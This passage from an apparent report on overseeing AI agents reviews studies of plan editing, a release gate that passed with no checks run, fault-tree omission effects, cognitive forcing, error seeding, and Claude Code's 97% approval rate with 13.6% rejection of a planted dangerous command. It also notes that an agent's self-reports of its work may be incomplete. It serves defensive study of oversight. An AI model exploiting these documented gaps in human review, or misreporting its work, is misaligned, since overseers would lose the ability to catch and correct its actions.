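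Editing raised the success rate on that errand from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it also made perfect plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Even with a correct plan for a trip to Japan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it worked alone and only about 23% of the time when people could approve or change each action.

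*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stepping in as much once a problematic action was visible. Interviews and observations suggested that people intervened when they could see that a risky moment called for their judgement, and that having the controls to stop the agent was not enough.

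## Designing dashboards that show what has not been checked

The requirement checklist for Magentic-UI used a yellow question mark for anything the agent couldn't establish. Many automated checks have only two results, pass and fail, so a check that never ran must be recorded as one or the other. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that reported PASS for about two weeks although one part had checked nothing.

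### A pass from checks that never ran

A release gate runs a set of checks on a new version of a program and blocks the release if any check fails. One such gate checked a system that looks for specified conditions in stored sensor readings. Two of its checks tested for false alarms by confirming that the system reported nothing when there was nothing to find. Another eight tested for consistency.

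In the run Jeon describes, one of the databases was not ready. Every check that needed it produced an error, and the gate recorded those checks as "unavailable". Neither false-alarm check ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate passed the release, taking only 48 seconds because much of the checking was not done.

The rule for false alarms had three steps:

1. Collect the checks that produced a result.
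2. Count how many of them found a violation.
3. Pass if the count is zero.

If no check produces a result, the collection is empty, the count is zero and the gate passes. The consistency rule had a similar fault. It tested whether every check that ran had succeeded, and blocked the release only if the answer was "false". Six checks succeeded and two didn't run, so the answer was "true". If none of the eight had run, the program would have returned a value meaning "no answer", and the gate would still have passed because that value isn't "false".

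The repair made the gate compare the number of checks that ran with the number expected. The repair also added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The last row of the table is an invented example.

| Part of the gate | Expected | Ran | Violations | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, original run | 2 | 0 | 0 | pass | unable to determine |
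| Consistency, original run | 8 | 6 | 0 | pass | unable to determine |
| Consistency, after the gaps were closed | 8 | 8 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Consistency, with one violation | 8 | 8 | 1 | fail | fail |

The expected number of checks comes from their definitions, so it goes up automatically when someone adds one. The first build after the repair failed because only six of the eight checks had run, the same count that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input on which no checks run, which is easy and would have exposed this fault immediately.

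This is one author's account of an unnamed system that outsiders can't inspect. Jeon also looked only at the two rules that decided this run, so other parts of the gate may have worked differently. But the main point doesn't depend on trusting the account, because an empty set contains no violations. The account doesn't describe how the gate's repeated passes affected what the team did, so it is evidence about the metric but not about people's judgement.

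### What "eight of eight" leaves out

When a check ran but failed to detect what it should have, the repaired gate displayed the result but still didn't block the release. One detector was being triggered by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would have passed the release even if that detector had stopped working.

The expected number also includes only checks that somebody has written, so "eight of eight", like full code coverage, can leave out a requirement.

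Jeon made a similar mistake while writing the paper. A tool that searched changed files for confidential terms dropped deleted files before counting, so its count of "three of three" looked complete even though four files had changed.

Even a correct denominator can be the wrong one for a decision. Jeon reports that, in a follow-up measurement on the same system, the share of database rows with a recognised origin label rose from 36.1% to 98.4%. Neither of the two automated decisions that the labels were supposed to protect changed, because neither used any of the newly labelled rows.

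### Do people notice what a list leaves out?

An experiment from 1978 suggests that people make too little allowance for missing items. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each.

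Two other groups saw a tree with three branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put those failures under "all other problems". For example, students who saw the full tree put 39.0% of failures under starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under "other". For students who saw the tree without those three branches, "other" should have been 46.8%, but it was only 14.0%. The last column of the table gives the actual rise in "other" as a share of the expected rise.

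| Group | People | "Other" should be | "Other" was | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures and the students moved 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still moved less than half of the missing failures.

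The instructions had warned everyone that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a general warning and a row for everything else were not enough. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less common overall.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of causes they aren't shown (availability). They may put a missing cause under one of the remaining headings, such as a starter problem under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which is often reasonable (credibility). If trust is part of the explanation, gaps may be especially hard to notice on a polished dashboard from a respected supplier.

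The experiment suggests that dashboards should name the things nobody has checked, because a footnote or an "other risks" row probably won't make reviewers allow for them. The evidence is indirect, since participants were estimating how often cars fail, not deciding whether to accept work.

### Listing untested requirements

Suppose an agent has written the shipping function, and the shop also wants its members to get free shipping on every order. A dashboard could take its rows from the shop's request instead of from the tests:

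| Requirement | Agent's report | Independent check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders above 50 ship free | done | test passed | pass |
| Non-members pay 5 on orders below 50 | done | test passed | pass |
| An order of exactly 50 ships free | done | no test exists | not checked |
| Members always ship free | done | test couldn't reach the member database | unable to determine |

An ordinary display might summarise this as "2 of 2 tests passed". The table shows that two of the four requirements have not been checked, and which two they are. It also separates two kinds of gap. Somebody still has to write a test for the third row, but the fourth already has one, which only needs to be rerun once the database connection is fixed.

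Jeon makes a similar distinction for any counter that reads zero. The zero may mean that a rule examined the data and found nothing wrong, that no input could have triggered the rule, or that the rule never ran. If a dashboard shows only "0 violations", the reviewer has to guess which of these is true.

An explicit record of gaps can change how easy a system seems to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded what 24 AI systems that carry out research had made public, and marked missing information as missing instead of inferring it. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Someone who saw only the first figure might think most of these systems were easy to check.

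Nobody seems to have tested whether a list of unchecked requirements helps reviewers find more faults. The fault-tree experiment gives some reason to expect that it would, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked the list of the agent's assumptions, which has a similar purpose. But if the agent writes the list of unchecked requirements, it will probably leave out any requirement it overlooked while doing the task. The person who made the request could instead write the first version before seeing the result, then add to it later.

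### Separating the agent's report from independent checks

The table above puts the agent's report and the independent check in separate columns because they are different kinds of evidence. A single green tick would hide which one a reviewer was relying on.

A check can look independent when it is not. In the system Jeon studied, one routine tested whether a repair had worked by reading 24 values, all of which the system itself had written. Another routine read none of the 45 rows the system had just written, but took eight rows from elsewhere and reported success. A useful dashboard would therefore show the source of each check's evidence as well as whether the check passed.

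*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. Software could do some of this comparison, but the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used for a similar job was unreliable. A dashboard that uses such a model would also need to show the model's error rate.

No one has directly tested this design with reviewers either. The main argument for it is that it takes little effort and keeps information that a combined tick discards.

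### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

Changing the order in which reviewers see things has more experimental evidence behind it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick decisions and push people to think. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photos of meals. For each, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions.

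Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers pooled the three designs for their main comparison.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
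| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient and replacement on all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When people chose which ingredient to replace, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI.

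The forcing designs also didn't make people more accurate overall, so if people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages in the table imply that their accuracy in choosing the right ingredient fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. That probably isn't a good trade for someone planning dinner, but it could be for someone reviewing payment software, where accepting a fault is much worse than questioning good code.

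The study doesn't show that deciding first caused the improvement. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and a 30-second delay may have worked as well as an initial judgement. Bierstaker and colleagues' experiment, which used control tables that clients had filled in, is closer to a reviewer's job and gives more support for judging first.

Buçinca and colleagues report in their abstract that the forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This is true of the full decision, where accuracy on questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11% for the first group and from 3% to 6% for the second. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the second group may still benefit on simpler judgements.

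Researchers don't know how long the benefit lasts. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that studies have mostly tested such methods within single sessions. A reviewer who has to record a judgement fifty times a day may start typing whatever the form accepts, much as surgical staff ticked boxes for conversations that hadn't happened.

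A team overseeing a coding agent could ask the reviewer to name one risky input and its expected result before the display shows whether the tests passed. This would prompt the reviewer to think of the right thing to test, the step that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* found hardest. Mitchell and colleagues add that recording a reviewer's first view lets others examine it later.

### Planting known errors

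None of these designs measures how well reviewers are doing. One way to measure this is to plant errors in the work without telling reviewers where they are, and count how many they catch. In software, this is called error seeding. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that reviewers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

The results also allow an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in an agent's work, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real errors:

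share of planted errors found = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

estimated number of real errors = 9 ÷ 0.60 = 15

estimated number remaining = 15 − 9 = 6

The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers find only 30% of real errors, there were 30 real errors and 21 remain. If they find 90%, there were 10 and one remains.

This assumption is hard to satisfy, because people tend to plant errors they can easily think of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 9 of 12 silent defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in the class-times task. If a team planted errors like the billing fault and found 9 real ones, it would estimate that 3 remained. If the real errors were all like the class-times fault, the best estimate would be 99 remaining.

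Chance adds more uncertainty. With 12 of 20 planted errors found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so between 2 and 16 real errors might remain even if real and planted errors are equally hard to find. A dashboard should show that range instead of only the estimate of 6.

Reviewers who know that errors may be planted could also become more careful, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may have done after seeing their first results. That is good for the work, but the detection rate would then show how well people review when they expect a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such monitoring for workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure instead of the job. A team also has to make sure that its planted errors can't do damage and never reach the finished product.

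Despite these problems, error seeding has an important advantage over the other designs because it compares reviewers' decisions with known right answers. Its estimate of remaining errors may be poor, but a low detection rate on easy planted errors is clear evidence that something is wrong with the review.

### When a person has approved every action

Companies sometimes offer human approval as evidence that an agent is under control. "A person approved every action" is a completeness metric about the overseer, the person who supervises the agent and decides whether to accept its work. It measures how many actions someone approved, but not whether they read them or would have stopped a dangerous one.

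Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore also ran a test with a planted error. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Nothing dangerous would have run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

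These figures limit the diagnostic value of an approval. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe one, an approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (100 ÷ 86.4). Such an approval would be about as informative as the nurses' ticks in the Copenhagen operating room.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At that stage, they were at most about 1.05 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have approved commands more readily from the start.

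Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake wouldn't damage their own projects, and developers may be more careful with their own code. Still, the detection rate for a clearly dangerous command was only 13.6%, so even a large improvement would leave many such commands approved.

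An approval record may also include actions that nobody saw. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line tool had set up rules that automatically approve some commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A dashboard should count automatic approvals separately from decisions a person made about a particular action.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. But a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or want a different style, so the figure doesn't show that people are good at finding faults in plans. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment usually weren't good at finding them.

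Other records of activity have the same weakness as approvals. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment and found that people could keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. One user said that as long as the goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving".

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These may be useful warnings, but a reviewer can spend a long time on the wrong part of the work. Testing whether the patterns predict missed faults would require planting errors.

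### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act's requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.

A complete approval log would be poor evidence that overseers were vigilant, since Anthropic's testers could have produced one while accepting most of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules listing what overseers must be able to do give little indication of whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

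Telling overseers about automation bias would probably help somewhat. It helped the students in Skitka's training experiment, though they still followed many wrong directions. Discouragingly, Jeon recorded 11 new instances of mistaking a description of a system for evidence of its state while writing a paper about that mistake, and several were in tools built to prevent it. A company that wanted to show that its overseers are vigilant could publish, alongside its approval log, the share of planted errors they catch and how that share changes over a working day.
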